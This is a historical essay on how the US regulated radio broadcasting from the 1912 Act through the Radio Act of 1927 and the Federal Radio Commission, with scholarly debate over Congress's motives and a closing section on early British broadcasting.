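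The department had begun to assign frequencies, although the 1912 Act had not clearly authorised anyone to do so. It was careful to describe the Class B frequencies as belonging to places rather than stations, but it had evidently considered existing stations when choosing the places.

The third conference opened in October 1924 and followed the same pattern. It recommended more Class A frequencies, and the department extended the band to 1,500 kilohertz, beyond the range of many receivers. Class B stations could experiment with up to 5,000 watts. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) wanted a limit of 50,000 watts, which shocked the other delegates. Broadcasting now had 96 frequencies, although the department had informally promised six of the best to Canada.

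### Why stations cooperated, and why it got harder

For several years most stations kept to wavelengths and hours that the department probably could not have enforced. They did so partly because a station that broke a time-sharing agreement drowned out its own signal along with its rival's. Few stations earned anything directly from broadcasting, so they also lost little by giving up an hour. The owners had helped to make the rules, and the department did not force the 360-metre stations to move.

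The department's ability to offer frequencies probably mattered most. Each of the first three conferences led to more frequencies, and a station that accepted the technical standards for Class B got a better frequency. This ended in 1925, when the frequencies ran out. The department tried spacing Class B stations 7.5 kilohertz apart instead of 10, but this failed. In October 1925 it announced that it would generally stop licensing new stations.

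About 500 people came to the fourth conference on 9 November. The Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926) prints Hoover's opening speech, which gives the best official count of the industry before the collapse. The country had 578 stations, and more than 175 applicants were waiting. "There are more vehicles on the roads than can get by," Hoover said. In a year, the number of stations equipped to use 500 watts or more had risen from 115 to 197, and their combined power from 67,500 to 236,500 watts. Stations sharing a frequency had to be farther apart as their power increased, and every frequency already had at least one station.

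Hoover rejected both widening the broadcast band and dividing airtime further. A wider band would take frequencies from amateurs, and most existing receivers could not tune to them. Dividing airtime further would ruin the better stations, because a good station cost more than $150,000 to build and often more than $100,000 a year to run, and most of that cost was the same whether it broadcast one day a week or seven. He argued that six good stations on full time would give a community as many hours as eighteen on one-third time, with better programmes.

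He wanted the federal government to control wavelengths, power and interference. He saw choosing which applicants got wavelengths as a separate, "semijudicial" job that he did not want to leave to any single official, and he suggested giving each community a large voice in it. He also warned that letting existing stations keep their places permanently, regardless of the service they gave, would give them a monopoly.

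The conference supported issuing no more licences. Many of those attending already had stations, so this would do them little harm. The National Association of Broadcasters proposed that Congress make "convenience and necessity" the test for a licence, with due consideration for existing stations, and let the Secretary apply it subject to appeal in the courts. E. F. McDonald, the head of the Zenith Radio Corporation in Chicago, was a member of the conference's committee on legislation. By 19 December his company was broadcasting on a frequency that the department had not assigned to it.

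### The first court defeat

The courts had already ruled, in a case about wireless telegrams rather than broadcasting, that Hoover could not refuse a licence. The Intercity Radio Company had sent commercial telegrams between New York and other cities since January 1920. Hoover refused to renew its licence when it ran out in November 1921, because he could not find a wavelength on which it would avoid interfering with government and private stations. The company sued, and a court in Washington ordered him to issue the licence.

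The Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia upheld the order on 5 February 1923. Justice Van Orsdel (1923), in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc*, relied on what Congress had intended in 1912. The House committee had compared the licences to the papers the government issued to some 25,000 merchant ships, and the chairman of the Senate committee had said that the Secretary would have to grant them. The Attorney General had told the Secretary the same thing in October 1912, ten weeks after the Act became law. The department had therefore known for a decade that it probably had no right to refuse anyone a licence.

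The ruling required Hoover to license everybody, but it apparently let him choose their wavelengths. Van Orsdel held that the Secretary had to name a wavelength in each licence and could use his judgement to choose the one likely to cause least interference. The second conference met six weeks later, and the frequency plan of May 1923 depended on this power. The halt to licensing in 1925 went against the requirement to license everybody, and White writes that Hoover knew it was legally doubtful.

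### Zenith's two hours a week

Zenith made radio receivers and wanted its Chicago station, WJAZ, to be a showcase for them. It had a Class B licence, but there were not enough Class B frequencies to go round. The licence, which Judge Wilkerson (1926), in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, reprinted with his decision, let the station broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only if General Electric's station in Denver did not want the time. Zenith moved to 329.5 metres, or 910 kilohertz, one of the six frequencies promised to Canada, and broadcast outside its hours. (The decision gives the authorised wavelength as 332.4 metres, which is about 902 kilohertz and was not in the department's plan. White gives 930 kilohertz, or 322.4 metres, so the figure in the decision is probably a misprint.)

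According to White, Zenith thought it had found a small loophole that applied only to a few stations with "developmental" licences, and did not intend to bring down the whole system. The licence's standard text gave this reading some support, since it allowed special tests with "any amount of power or any wave lengths", at times and under conditions that would cause the least interference.

The government prosecuted Zenith and McDonald under the first section of the 1912 Act, which made it a crime to transmit except in accordance with a licence. Both sides agreed on the facts, and on 16 April 1926 Wilkerson found for the defendants. He reasoned that Congress had put the regulations into the Act itself and had not let the Secretary add any. The Act mentioned a station's licensed hours, but Wilkerson thought this probably referred to the division of each hour between naval and private stations.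 If it meant more, he wrote, Congress had given the Secretary no standard for deciding between Zenith and General Electric, and the Act might be unconstitutional. He also thought a court should not stretch an unclear criminal law to cover the case.

This decision was narrower than its reputation. White describes it as upholding WJAZ's right to choose its own frequency, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes it as a ruling that the Secretary had no discretion to attach conditions to licences. But Wilkerson also wrote that everything Zenith had done fell under a ban in another part of the Act, which barred many private stations from using wavelengths above 200 metres without the Secretary's special permission. The penalty was $100, and the government could revoke the licence of a station that kept breaking the rule. The prosecutors had not charged Zenith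 with this offence. Doing so might have let the department keep some control, though Wilkerson only assumed for the sake of argument that the ban was valid.

### Hoover gives up control

The department considered an appeal and waited for Congress. Both houses passed radio bills, but in early July members went home until December without reconciling them. Hoover asked the Justice Department what powers he had. William Donovan, the acting Attorney General, answered on 8 July 1926 that, outside the government's own band, Hoover had to license every qualified applicant and could not fix a station's frequency, power or hours. Donovan's opinion was not binding, but it made an appeal look hopeless. The next day Hoover gave up trying to regulate broadcasting and asked the stations to regulate themselves.

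At first, most of them did. White finds relatively few changes in the first few months, then a rush. About 200 new stations opened in eight months. There were 732 when the next regulator took over in 1927, which suggests that the number had fallen to roughly 530 by July 1926, during the halt to licensing.

Many stations also changed frequency, mostly moving from the crowded upper end of the band to the Class B frequencies. There was no official list of these changes, so in late 1926 the magazine Radio Broadcast compiled its own. It warned that some stations had tried a new frequency for an evening or two and then gone back. The list's entries for stations in and near New York show the shift toward Class B.

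| Station | Assigned frequency (kilohertz) | Adopted wavelength (metres) | Equivalent frequency (kilohertz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBBR, Rossville, New York | 1,100 | 416.4 | 720 |
| WHAP, New York | 1,250 | 431.0 | 696 |
| WBNY, New York | 1,410 | 302.8 | 990 |
| WMSG, New York | 1,410 | 302.8 | 990 |
| WODA, Paterson, New Jersey | 1,340 | 390.9 | 767 |

WHAP and WODA chose frequencies that were not in the ten-kilohertz plan. WHAP settled between two established stations, WJZ on 660 kilohertz and WOR on 740. A Chicago station, WOBB, reportedly moved to 540, below the broadcasting band. American stations soon occupied all six Canadian frequencies.

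No official total shows how much power the stations were using by then. The department kept publishing lists, but in the one for 31 December 1926 it warned that the power and wavelength figures came from the owners' applications and might not match what the stations actually used.

Interference was worst in New York and Chicago, and night-time whistles spread across the country. On 11 February 1927 eleven stations on the Pacific coast staged an "Interference Hour". They paired off and deliberately spoiled each other's signals from eight to nine in the evening, then returned to their usual wavelengths and asked listeners to support a radio bill in the Senate. Radio sales also fell. In *Dip in Radio Sales from 1926-1927*, Neff (2007) thinks the Zenith decision was the most likely cause but accepts that there were many other possible causes. The timing alone cannot show which was responsible.

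### The Oak Leaves case

With no regulator to complain to, established stations went to court. The Chicago Tribune had broadcast on 302.8 metres since December 1925 and had more than 500,000 listeners, mainly in the city. In September 1926 a rival Chicago station, run by Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station and others, moved close to that wavelength. According to Moultry's summary of *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength for a considerable time, had spent heavily on the station, and was associated with the wavelength in the public's mind. The newcomers replied that nobody could own a wavelength and that their signal, 40 kilohertz away, caused no interference.

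The Tribune had already won a temporary order keeping its rival off its wavelength, and the rival asked the court to cancel it. On 17 November 1926 the Circuit Court of Cook County sided with the Tribune, holding that a station established on a wavelength had a better right to it than a later arrival. Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927) welcomed the precedent but noted that the court's jurisdiction was limited. Other stations followed the Tribune's example. WHN in New York hired a former mayor, John Hylan, to sue a station that was causing a steady whistle on WHN's programmes.

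### The Radio Act of 1927

When Congress returned in December, it first passed a short stopgap resolution. The resolution, as printed in the U.S. Code, limited new and renewed broadcasting licences to ninety days and required every applicant to sign away any claim, as against the United States, to a right in a wavelength. A station could still have a better claim than its neighbour, as the Tribune did, but it could not use that claim against the government.

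The two houses still disagreed about who should be in charge. The House wanted the Secretary of Commerce and the Senate wanted an independent commission. Their compromise was the Radio Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 23 February 1927, and which *Radio Laws of the U S* reprints. These were its main provisions:

- A Federal Radio Commission of five members, one from each of five zones, would license stations for one year. Most of its powers would then pass to the Secretary of Commerce, with the commission deciding disputed cases.
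- The licensing authority could set a station's frequency, power, hours and location, and could grant a licence only if this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".
- A broadcasting licence could last up to three years. It gave the holder the use of a channel "but not the ownership thereof", and every applicant had to sign the same kind of waiver as before.
- The authority had to distribute licences, frequencies and power fairly among the states and communities that applied for them.
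- It could not license a company that a federal court had found guilty of monopolising radio communication.
- It could not censor programmes, although the Act banned obscene, indecent or profane language. A station that gave time to one candidate for public office had to offer the others equal opportunities, and it had to announce when someone had paid for a programme.
- An applicant who was refused a licence could appeal to the Court of Appeals in Washington, which could change the decision as well as cancel it.
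- Breaking the commission's rules carried a fine of up to $500 for each offence. Breaking the Act itself carried up to $5,000, five years in prison, or both.

The Act fixed the weaknesses that the courts and Donovan had found. Intercity had won because the Secretary could not refuse a licence, and now the commission could. Wilkerson had asked what standard the Secretary should use to divide time between two stations, and Congress supplied one in a very broad phrase that the Act did not define. Much of the rest came from the conferences. The broadcasters had proposed a test of convenience and necessity and appeals to the courts in 1925, and Hoover had argued that no single official should choose who went on the air.

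The new law gave existing stations sixty days before they needed a licence. The commission therefore began with 732 stations already on the air and 96 frequencies for them, six of which it would have to give back to Canada.

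## Why Congress acted in 1927 and what its commission did

The disorder that followed Hoover's retreat in July 1926 explains why Congress finished a radio law that winter, after years of unfinished bills, but not why it chose that particular law. In the Oak Leaves case, a Chicago judge had just shown that a court could stop interference by protecting whichever station had used a wavelength first, much as the law protected homesteaders on unclaimed land. Congress decided instead that nobody could own a frequency, and had a commission lend frequencies to stations for free. Scholars have disagreed about the reason since 1959.

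### Coase: a mistake about scarcity

In *The Federal Communications Commission*, the economist Ronald Coase (1959) argued that Congress wanted to prevent interference and wrongly believed that only the government could do it. Legislators saw that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so they concluded that an official had to choose who got them. Coase replied that almost everything people use is scarce. If one person sows wheat on a field and another parks cars on it, they interfere with each other. The usual remedy is to give someone the exclusive right to the field and let prices determine who ends up with it. Coase argued that the government could define rights to frequencies in the same way and auction them.

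The economic argument has held up well. Preventing interference requires deciding which frequencies stations can use, where and when, but not deciding who gets them. The United States began auctioning licences for some other radio services in 1994, and Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, reports that the auctions caused no confusion over who could use the airwaves.

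Coase's history is weaker. Senators discussed private rights in frequencies at length in January 1926, although Coase wrote that people opposed prices only because the possibility "has never been seriously faced". *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) quotes the hearings. Stephen Davis, the Commerce Department's solicitor, explained that the department normally gave the licence to whoever bought a station's equipment, because otherwise an owner who died or went bankrupt would leave equipment worth only its scrap value. Senator James Couzens of Michigan objected that one company could then monopolise Chicago by buying up its stations, and he did not want Congress "creating a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast". Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska had a bill to make broadcasters give up any claim to own a wavelength. He wanted such claims to surface "now, and not 25 years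 from now", while Congress could still deal with them easily.

These senators understood that a frequency could become a private asset with a price, and they wanted to prevent that. A narrower version of Coase's claim still holds, because a government auction is different from a right that goes to the first user. The earliest auction proposal that Hazlett lists was made in 1951 by a law student, Leo Herzel. In 1927 a committee of the American Bar Association proposed a licence fee, and in 1929 the Senate asked the new commission for a schedule of fees. The House passed a fee bill in 1932, but it never became law. The commission's fees would have depended on a station's power and hours, so they would have raised money without deciding who got which frequency.

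### Hazlett: a bargain with the broadcasters

The economist Thomas Hazlett called Coase's explanation the "error theory" and rejected it. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, argued that everyone involved understood property rights in radio and that the Act served the people who shaped it. His argument depends on rents, economists' term for the extra income from holding something scarce. A free licence for a good frequency brought rents as long as few other stations could get one.

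In Hazlett's account, established broadcasters and politicians struck a bargain. The broadcasters accepted a vague duty to serve the public, and in return the commission could keep newcomers out. A rule of first use would also have protected existing stations, but it would have let new stations claim any unused frequency. Politicians gained influence over programmes that the First Amendment would have denied them directly, because stations had to renew their licences every few years and so had reason not to annoy the people who renewed them.

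The National Association of Broadcasters had proposed a test of "convenience and necessity" at Hoover's 1925 conference. Senator Clarence Dill of Washington, the Act's main author in the Senate, wrote in his 1938 book *Radio Law* that commercial broadcasters had first suggested a public interest standard. He also wrote that Congress had intended from the beginning "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths". Although Dill was writing eleven years later, this is strong evidence that Congress knowingly rejected private ownership. It is poor evidence of motive, since a senator who sincerely feared monopoly could have written the same sentence.

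Hazlett's most serious charge is that Hoover let the disorder of 1926 grow to force Congress to act. Hoover did not appeal the Zenith decision, and Hazlett can explain his response only as strategy. A review of Hazlett's later book, published by the Hoover Institution, repeats a remark from Hoover's memoirs that one obstacle to legislation had been "the very success of the voluntary system".

The remark shows that Hoover knew order on the air made a law harder to get, but not that he ended the order on purpose. He had lost in court twice, and the Justice Department, which would have had to argue an appeal, had told him he lacked the power he was claiming. He also asked stations to regulate themselves, and for some months most did. He had been asking for a law since 1922, so he could have welcomed the disorder without planning it.

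Hazlett also describes the years before 1926 as a working system of property rights, in which the Commerce Department protected whoever had used a frequency first. Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, makes the same case and quotes the commission's later description of 1921 to 1926 as "five years of orderly development". The period was fairly orderly, but the Intercity and Zenith cases showed that the department could not have enforced much of that order. The Oak Leaves ruling gave an established station an enforceable right, but only through a county court, and night-time signals crossed state lines. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, calls it a myth that property rights would have worked better than the 1927 Act, and attributes the myth to a failure to understand the constraints on decision-makers.

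### The timing of Oak Leaves

Hazlett presented the Act as a deliberate rejection of the Oak Leaves ruling. Twight (1998), in *What Congressmen Knew and When They Knew It*, objected that this gets the order of events wrong. The judge ruled on 17 November 1926, but both houses had passed radio bills before adjourning in early July, and by Dill's account both bills barred broadcasters from claiming to own wavelengths. Howell had been pressing the point since January. (Moss and Fein place the two bills at the end of 1926, but the House debate they quote took place in the session that ended in July.) The ruling therefore cannot explain why Congress rejected ownership of wavelengths.

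The Oak Leaves decision may still have made Congress hurry. The Congressional Record printed it on 10 December, a member of the House called it a "famous case", and that month Congress passed a stopgap resolution that made applicants sign away claims to wavelengths. In *Oak Leaves and the origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, Hazlett (1998) replied to Twight that the case "helped motivate" Congress and that Twight's paper supported his account. This more modest claim is consistent with the dates. The historian Hugh Aitken, whom Moss and Fein quote, thought this was a lot to attribute to a single state court decision, though he agreed that people discussed it widely.

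Twight disagreed with Hazlett about Oak Leaves but shared his suspicion of the people involved. Twight argues that supporters of the bill orchestrated the impression of chaos, that some members of Congress manipulated what others could find out, and that personal ties between officials produced the key legal opinion behind the 1927 Act. That opinion is presumably the one William Donovan gave in July 1926, after which Hoover gave up control. If so, Twight's claim weakens the innocent explanation of Hoover's retreat, because Hoover may have known what Donovan would say. But a federal judge had reached much the same conclusion about the 1912 Act three months earlier, so Donovan's reading was not eccentric.

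### Moss and Fein: fear of a few owners

Moss and Fein accept that legislators knew they could make frequencies private property, and think the legislators had a respectable reason to refuse. Radio looked like an unusually powerful political tool, and there was room for only a limited number of stations. If stations could own and sell their frequencies, a few rich buyers might decide what the country heard.

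This fear appears throughout the hearings and debates. In 1924 Hoover told a House committee that no person or group should ever have the right to decide what communication reached the American people. At the same hearings, a representative of independent stations imagined a monopoly's executive ordering stations to discuss only one religion, support one candidate and advertise "only one kind of soap". The representative had a commercial interest in stopping larger rivals, but the members of Congress who made similar arguments usually did not. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas made the argument most carefully in 1926. He said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, competitors could start new ones, but if it bought the main radio stations, nobody could, because the number of stations was limited. Johnson then opposed the House bill because he thought it was too weak against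 monopoly.

Several provisions of the Act fit this account better than they fit Hazlett's. The Act barred foreigners, and any company in which they could vote more than a fifth of the stock, from holding broadcasting licences. Existing broadcasters gained nothing from this, because it reduced the number of people who could buy their stations. The Act also restricted common ownership of radio and wire systems, clearly with the telephone company AT&T in mind. Some support for choosing stations in the public interest came from people who could expect no rents. In 1926 the American Civil Liberties Union suggested that if three labour unions already had stations in a district, a bank might deserve the next licence ahead of a fourth union. Hazlett (1987), a working paper, quotes this as evidence that even defenders of free speech had not considered letting the market decide.

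Moss and Fein admit that we may never know the legislators' true motives. A politician who wanted leverage over broadcasters would have had good reason to talk about monopoly. The legislators' argument also had a gap, because the country already had antitrust laws and Coase thought it unnecessary to give a radio regulator the same job. Moss and Fein answer that antitrust law deals with restraint of trade, while Congress was worried about restraint of opinion. They acknowledge that the Act's supporters never fully explained this, and presume it seemed too obvious to need saying.

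The evidence does not support a single motive. Legislators clearly knew that frequencies could become property, which counts against Coase's account. Many of them said consistently for years that they feared concentrated ownership, and broadcasters who already had stations expected the new rules to favor them. The same law could have been meant both to limit concentration and to help existing broadcasters. A member of Congress could have voted for it for either reason, or simply because constituents were complaining about whistles on their radios.

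### A commission without staff

The Federal Radio Commission first met on 15 March 1927, and in October 1928 it sent Congress an account of its first year and a half (Federal Radio Commission, 1928). By the end of November 1927 it had lost three of its first five members. John Dillon died on 8 October, Henry Bellows resigned on 31 October, and the chairman, Admiral W. H. G. Bullard, died on 24 November. For several months afterwards, Eugene Sykes was the only sitting member the Senate had confirmed. The commission had no legal division until June 1928 and no engineering division until August. Until then it borrowed experts from the army, the navy, the Justice Department and the Bureau of Standards.

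The commission spent $92,545 in the year to June 1928, most of it on salaries. That was less than Hoover's figure for running one good station. With that money it had to supervise about 700 broadcasters and every private ship, coastal and amateur station in the country.

The commission began by clearing American stations off the six frequencies promised to Canada. Forty-one stations were operating on those frequencies or close enough to interfere. It kept the existing broadcast band and the spacing between frequencies, and on 15 June 1927 it gave the country's stations new frequencies. This helped in the big cities, where stations had been too close together on the dial. But stations in different places still shared frequencies at night, and the whistles this caused ruined reception in the countryside. The commission wrote that it was "deluged" with complaints.

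In November the commission tried again, ordering stations to clear the frequencies from 600 to 1,000 kilohertz of interference by sharing time, reducing power or using any other method they could agree on. Meanwhile it issued broadcasters licences for 60 days at a time and kept extending them, although the Act allowed three years. It was too busy to look closely at other kinds of radio until January 1928, and that October it was still extending old ship and amateur licences because it had not had time to review them.

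The Radio Act gave the commission legal power on the day it became law. The commission did not get its staff until more than a year later, and it was still learning which stations interfered with each other. A working regulator needs legal power, staff and technical knowledge, so by that measure the response gap did not close in February 1927.

### Equal shares for unequal regions

Congress intervened again before the commission had settled anything. Ewin Davis, a Democratic representative from Tennessee who had called radio "the most potent political instrument of the future", sponsored an amendment that became law on 28 March 1928. The original Act had called for a fair distribution of service, but the Davis Amendment required the commission to give each of the five zones, as nearly as possible, an equal share of licences, frequencies, hours and power, and to divide each zone's share among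 its states by population.

The South had a grievance. The commission's approximate figures for June 1928 show how little power southern stations had:

| Zone | Population (millions) | Area (thousand square miles) | Stations | Total power (watts) | Watts per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Northeast) | 27.4 | 129 | 128 | 228,135 | 8.3 |
| Second (Pennsylvania, Ohio, Michigan and neighbours) | 28.1 | 248 | 112 | 109,990 | 3.9 |
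| Third (South) | 28.1 | 762 | 116 | 59,535 | 2.1 |
| Fourth (Midwest) | 26.8 | 658 | 206 | 162,805 | 6.1 |
| Fifth (West) | 11.3 | 1,774 | 134 | 67,145 | 6.0 |

The commission denied discriminating against the South. It said that the region had started with fewer stations and sent in fewer applications, and that most of the new stations the commission had approved were in the South.

Equal shares were a crude remedy. A station's signal covers an area, so the same number of stations served the Northeast much better than the West, which was almost fourteen times as large. The West was also entitled to a fifth of everything allocated, though it had only about 9 per cent of the population. The amendment let a zone borrow another's unused shares, but the commission found hardly any.

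The amendment is hard to explain with Hazlett's theory, because established stations in the Northeast and Midwest stood to lose by it, and the broadcasters' and manufacturers' associations asked the commission to apply it with as little change as possible. Moss and Fein's account doesn't predict it either, since treating regions equally is a different aim from having a variety of owners. The simplest explanation is that southern and western members of Congress wanted more radio for their own states.

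### General Order 32

The commission could not work out each zone's share until it knew how many stations would remain. That spring, in General Order 32, it listed 164 stations that it doubted deserved renewal and required each to show that keeping it on the air would serve the public interest. Ninety-one of them were in the crowded Midwest.

About 110 stations sent representatives to Washington for two weeks of hearings in July, and another 14 or so argued their cases in writing. The commission announced its decisions in the week of 20 August:

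| Outcome | Stations |
|---|---|
| No adverse action | 81 |
| Power substantially reduced | 12 |
| Put on probation | 4 |
| Kept on the air by merging with another station | 5 |
| Removed | 62 |

Of the 62 stations removed, 32 did not defend themselves, 4 gave up their licences, and the commission decided against 26. The hearings therefore closed far fewer stations than the order had threatened, although some of the 32 may have had small owners who could not afford to travel to Washington. Two Chicago stations whose power the commission had cut from 500 to 100 watts asked a federal court to declare the Act unconstitutional. The court upheld the Act and refused to block the cuts while the cases went on.

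Hazlett, in *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90*, writes that the new regime forced 200 stations, most of them non-profit, off the air "in almost no time". The commission's report shows only about 120 closures in its first year and a half: the 62 removals, 47 stations that gave up their licences on their own, and 13 portable stations that had to close, less two that reopened at fixed addresses. Some of the 47 may have left because the commission had given them poor frequencies or hours. The Federal Radio Commission's *FRC Annual Report Fiscal Year 1933* (1933) lists 599 stations on 30 June 1933, down from 732 when the commission took over. New stations opened in the meantime, so more than 133 must have closed, and 200 is possible over the whole period.

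### The new dial of November 1928

General Order 40, issued on 30 August 1928, divided the 90 American frequencies into classes. Forty were "cleared channels", eight for each zone, where a strong station could serve distant rural listeners at night without interference. Thirty-five were for regional stations of up to 1,000 watts, and two or three stations in different parts of the country usually shared each frequency. The remaining fifteen were for other stations, including local ones of around 100 watts. The new assignments took effect on 11 November, more than twenty months after the Radio Act became law.

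The owners of stations on the cleared channels gained most. The commission let them use 25,000 watts, and up to 50,000 as an experiment, when all the stations in the South combined had been using less than 60,000. The South and West also gained, because each now had as many of the best frequencies as the Northeast. Small stations lost, because many either had to share crowded frequencies, where only listeners close to the transmitter could hear them, or could broadcast only in the daytime.

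The commission expected excellent reception on 80 per cent of the frequencies. Four of the five members approved the plan. The chairman, Ira Robinson, voted against it because he thought the Davis Amendment called for gradual changes as stations applied, and that the power limits were too high. He wanted a limit of 10,000 watts.

Networks, which supplied the same programmes to stations across the country, did well too. The commission said it never favoured a station for belonging to one, and that some stations had joined only after receiving a good frequency. One was WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin, whose power the commission had raised from 250 to 1,000 watts so that President Coolidge could hear it at his summer home. In September 1928 the commission tried to stop cleared-channel stations within 300 miles of each other from carrying the same network programmes, except for one hour each evening.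 Listeners protested, and the Department of Commerce's *Radio Service Bulletin* records that the commission postponed the rule on 5 October, before it took effect.

The postponement weakens the claim that networks simply captured their regulator, because the objections the commission reported came from the public. But the commission preferred stations with broad, uncontroversial programmes. According to Hazlett, it regarded stations with a point of view as "propaganda stations". These included WCFL in Chicago, which had union ties, and WEVD in New York, named after the socialist Eugene V. Debs. In 1930 it took away a Los Angeles preacher's licence because his attacks on officials and other clergy were "sensational rather than instructive", although the Act barred it from censoring programmes.

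Moss and Fein concede that the commission favoured commercial stations and that the resulting networks were bland. They suggest that regulators saw bland stations as the least likely to tyrannise public opinion. That is possible, but Congress had wanted many independent voices, and the commission was suspicious of the most independent ones. The commission's choices are also weak evidence of what Congress intended, because different people made them, under pressure Congress had not foreseen.

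### The same rules in 1934

The commission kept its licensing powers until 1934, instead of handing most of them to the Secretary of Commerce after a year. According to the Federal Radio Commission's *FRC Annual Report Fiscal Year 1931* (1931), its work grew so much that it held 240 formal hearings in the year to June 1930, leaving the members little time for anything else. Examiners began hearing cases for them in September 1930.

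The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also regulated telegraph, telephone and cable lines. Congress re-enacted the 1927 radio law in full. According to the FCC's *Annual Report*, the section that issued licences "remained intact" and gained new duties.

In a follow-up to his 1990 article, Hazlett (2014) treats the re-enactment as a test of the three theories. By 1934 Congress had seen seven years of results, and it could have changed the 1927 rules if they had been a mistake or had failed to produce the variety that members wanted. It kept them, so in Hazlett's view they were giving Congress what it wanted.

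The argument has some force against Coase, especially since a Republican Congress passed the first law and a Democratic one passed the second. It has less force against Moss and Fein, because members who feared a private monopoly over opinion could have seen none on the airwaves in 1934 and thought the rules were working. Legislatures also often leave a law alone when nobody powerful is attacking it, whether or not it works well.

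By 1934 the commission's frequency assignments were enforceable, and courts had upheld them. The commission still had to judge who deserved a licence under a phrase that Congress had never defined, and its successor continued to do so by comparing applicants at hearings. When Congress first allowed licence auctions in 1993, it excluded radio and television stations.

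## Broadcasting in Britain and across Europe, 1922 to 1938

When broadcasting reached Britain, the government already had the legal power that Hoover lacked. The Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 required a licence to send or receive wireless signals and let the Postmaster General set the conditions. The Post Office could therefore refuse to license a station, limit what it broadcast and charge listeners.

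### One company instead of twenty-four

The Post Office first used this power to stop broadcasting. Early in 1920 the Marconi company broadcast speech and music twice a day from Chelmsford in Essex, and in June the soprano Nellie Melba sang there in a broadcast sponsored by the Daily Mail. Officials then apparently refused to license any more because the transmissions interfered with other stations. *British Broadcasting* (Coase 1950) quotes a newspaper complaint from that August that an airline pilot crossing the Channel in thick fog had tried to get weather and landing reports but could hear only a concert.

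Amateurs kept asking for broadcasts of speech and music, and at the end of 1921 sixty-three wireless societies petitioned for them. British listeners were already relying on concerts from The Hague. In February 1922 the Post Office let Marconi broadcast to the amateurs for fifteen minutes a week. The American broadcasting boom had more influence than the petition, because it showed British manufacturers how many receivers they could sell if Britain had a broadcasting service. By March several manufacturers had applied to start one.

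F. J. Brown, an assistant secretary at the Post Office, had spent that winter in the United States and attended part of Hoover's first radio conference. He came home impressed by how fast broadcasting was growing and by the need to limit the number of stations. He also repeated Hoover's warning against letting broadcasting be "drowned in advertising chatter". Coase suggests that Hoover's views may have had more effect in Britain than in the United States.

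That spring an official committee recommended letting rival manufacturers run stations in eight areas and agree among themselves how to share wavelengths. On 18 May 1922 officials met 24 firms that had applied and told them the Post Office would prefer a single company. The Postmaster General, Frederick Kellaway, later told the Commons that licensing all 24 would cause "a sort of chaos" worse than the American one.

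Preventing interference required limiting the number of stations, but several owners could have shared them. In 1923 E. H. Shaughnessy, the engineer in charge of the Post Office's wireless section, gave a different reason for the monopoly. People would have accused the Post Office of favouritism if it had chosen some firms and turned down others, so it avoided choosing by making them all join one company. Coase concludes that the monopoly solved an administrative problem for the civil service, and that people only later argued it was better for listeners. Hoover faced the same problem in 1925, when he did not want any single official to choose who went on the air, and Congress gave that job to a commission.

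The manufacturers soon gave in because they cared much more about selling receivers than about who ran the stations. They first split into two groups, probably over the terms on which Marconi would share its patents, and Kellaway agreed to license both. Two negotiators then tried to settle shared matters such as wavelengths, but found this so difficult that they agreed on a single company instead. Broadcasting began in London on 14 November 1922, before the British Broadcasting Company had registered or received its licence.

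### Listeners who built their own sets

The licence, issued in January 1923, allowed the company eight stations. The company could not take paid advertising, and it could broadcast news only from agencies the Postmaster General approved. Any British manufacturer could join by buying a £1 share, and members paid the company a royalty on the sets they sold. Each listener paid the Post Office ten shillings a year (half a pound), and the company received half. An ordinary listener's licence covered only sets made by members, which protected the members from foreign competition.

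The Post Office had a separate licence for experimenters who built their own sets, and expected few people to want one. But shops were selling parts for easy assembly at home, and home builders avoided the royalty on complete sets and often used foreign components. In January 1923 the Post Office suspended the experimenters' licences, and afterwards gave them only to people who were building a set rather than assembling bought parts. Most home builders then had no licence they could honestly take out, and by April an estimated 200,000 people had receivers without one. The Post Office had complete legal power over receivers, but for several months it could not collect the fee from many of the people listening.

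The company and the Postmaster General could not agree on a new licence, so in April 1923 he appointed a committee under Sir Frederick Sykes, a member of Parliament. Hansard's *Wireless Broadcasting* lists its members, who included Brown of the Post Office; John Reith, the company's general manager; and Viscount Burnham, who chaired the Newspaper Proprietors' Association.

The committee recommended a single ten-shilling licence that anyone could buy without answering questions. The company would receive 7s. 6d. of each fee, and royalties would end. The committee rejected advertising as the main source of income because airtime would be so scarce that only big firms could buy it, and because it thought advertisements would lower the standard of programmes. Newspapers, which depended on advertising, had asked for the ban to continue. The committee also rejected government-run stations because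 it expected people to suspect ministers of choosing news to suit their party, and expected officials to make the service "intolerably dull" by trying to avoid controversy.

According to Radio Broadcast (1925), the committee also recommended widening the broadcast band from 350–425 metres to 300–500, apart from a strip used by ships. This would increase the available bandwidth from about 150 kilohertz to about 370. The committee wanted the government to stay free to license other broadcasters and did not recommend a monopoly.

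The government accepted most of this, but kept the protection against foreign equipment until the end of 1924. In the autumn of 1923 it offered home builders a 15-shilling licence and promised not to prosecute them for having listened without one. Within ten days the number of licences rose from 180,000 to 414,000. The single ten-shilling licence followed in July 1924.

### Reith, the Crawford Committee and the corporation

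Reith was a Scottish engineer who saw broadcasting as a public service that should bring the best of human knowledge into as many homes as possible. He accepted that monopolies tend to become slack, but argued that only a single authority could maintain one policy and one set of standards throughout the country. He also thought that radio manufacturers should not own the broadcasting service.

In 1925 the government appointed a committee under the Earl of Crawford to decide what should follow the company's licence, which was due to expire at the end of 1926. Post Office officials told it that one authority could cover the country with the fewest wavelengths and would serve thinly populated districts that separate companies would neglect. A single authority would also save officials from dividing the licence money between rivals. They added that nobody had asked for another broadcasting licence,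 although the government had become free to grant one only ten months earlier.

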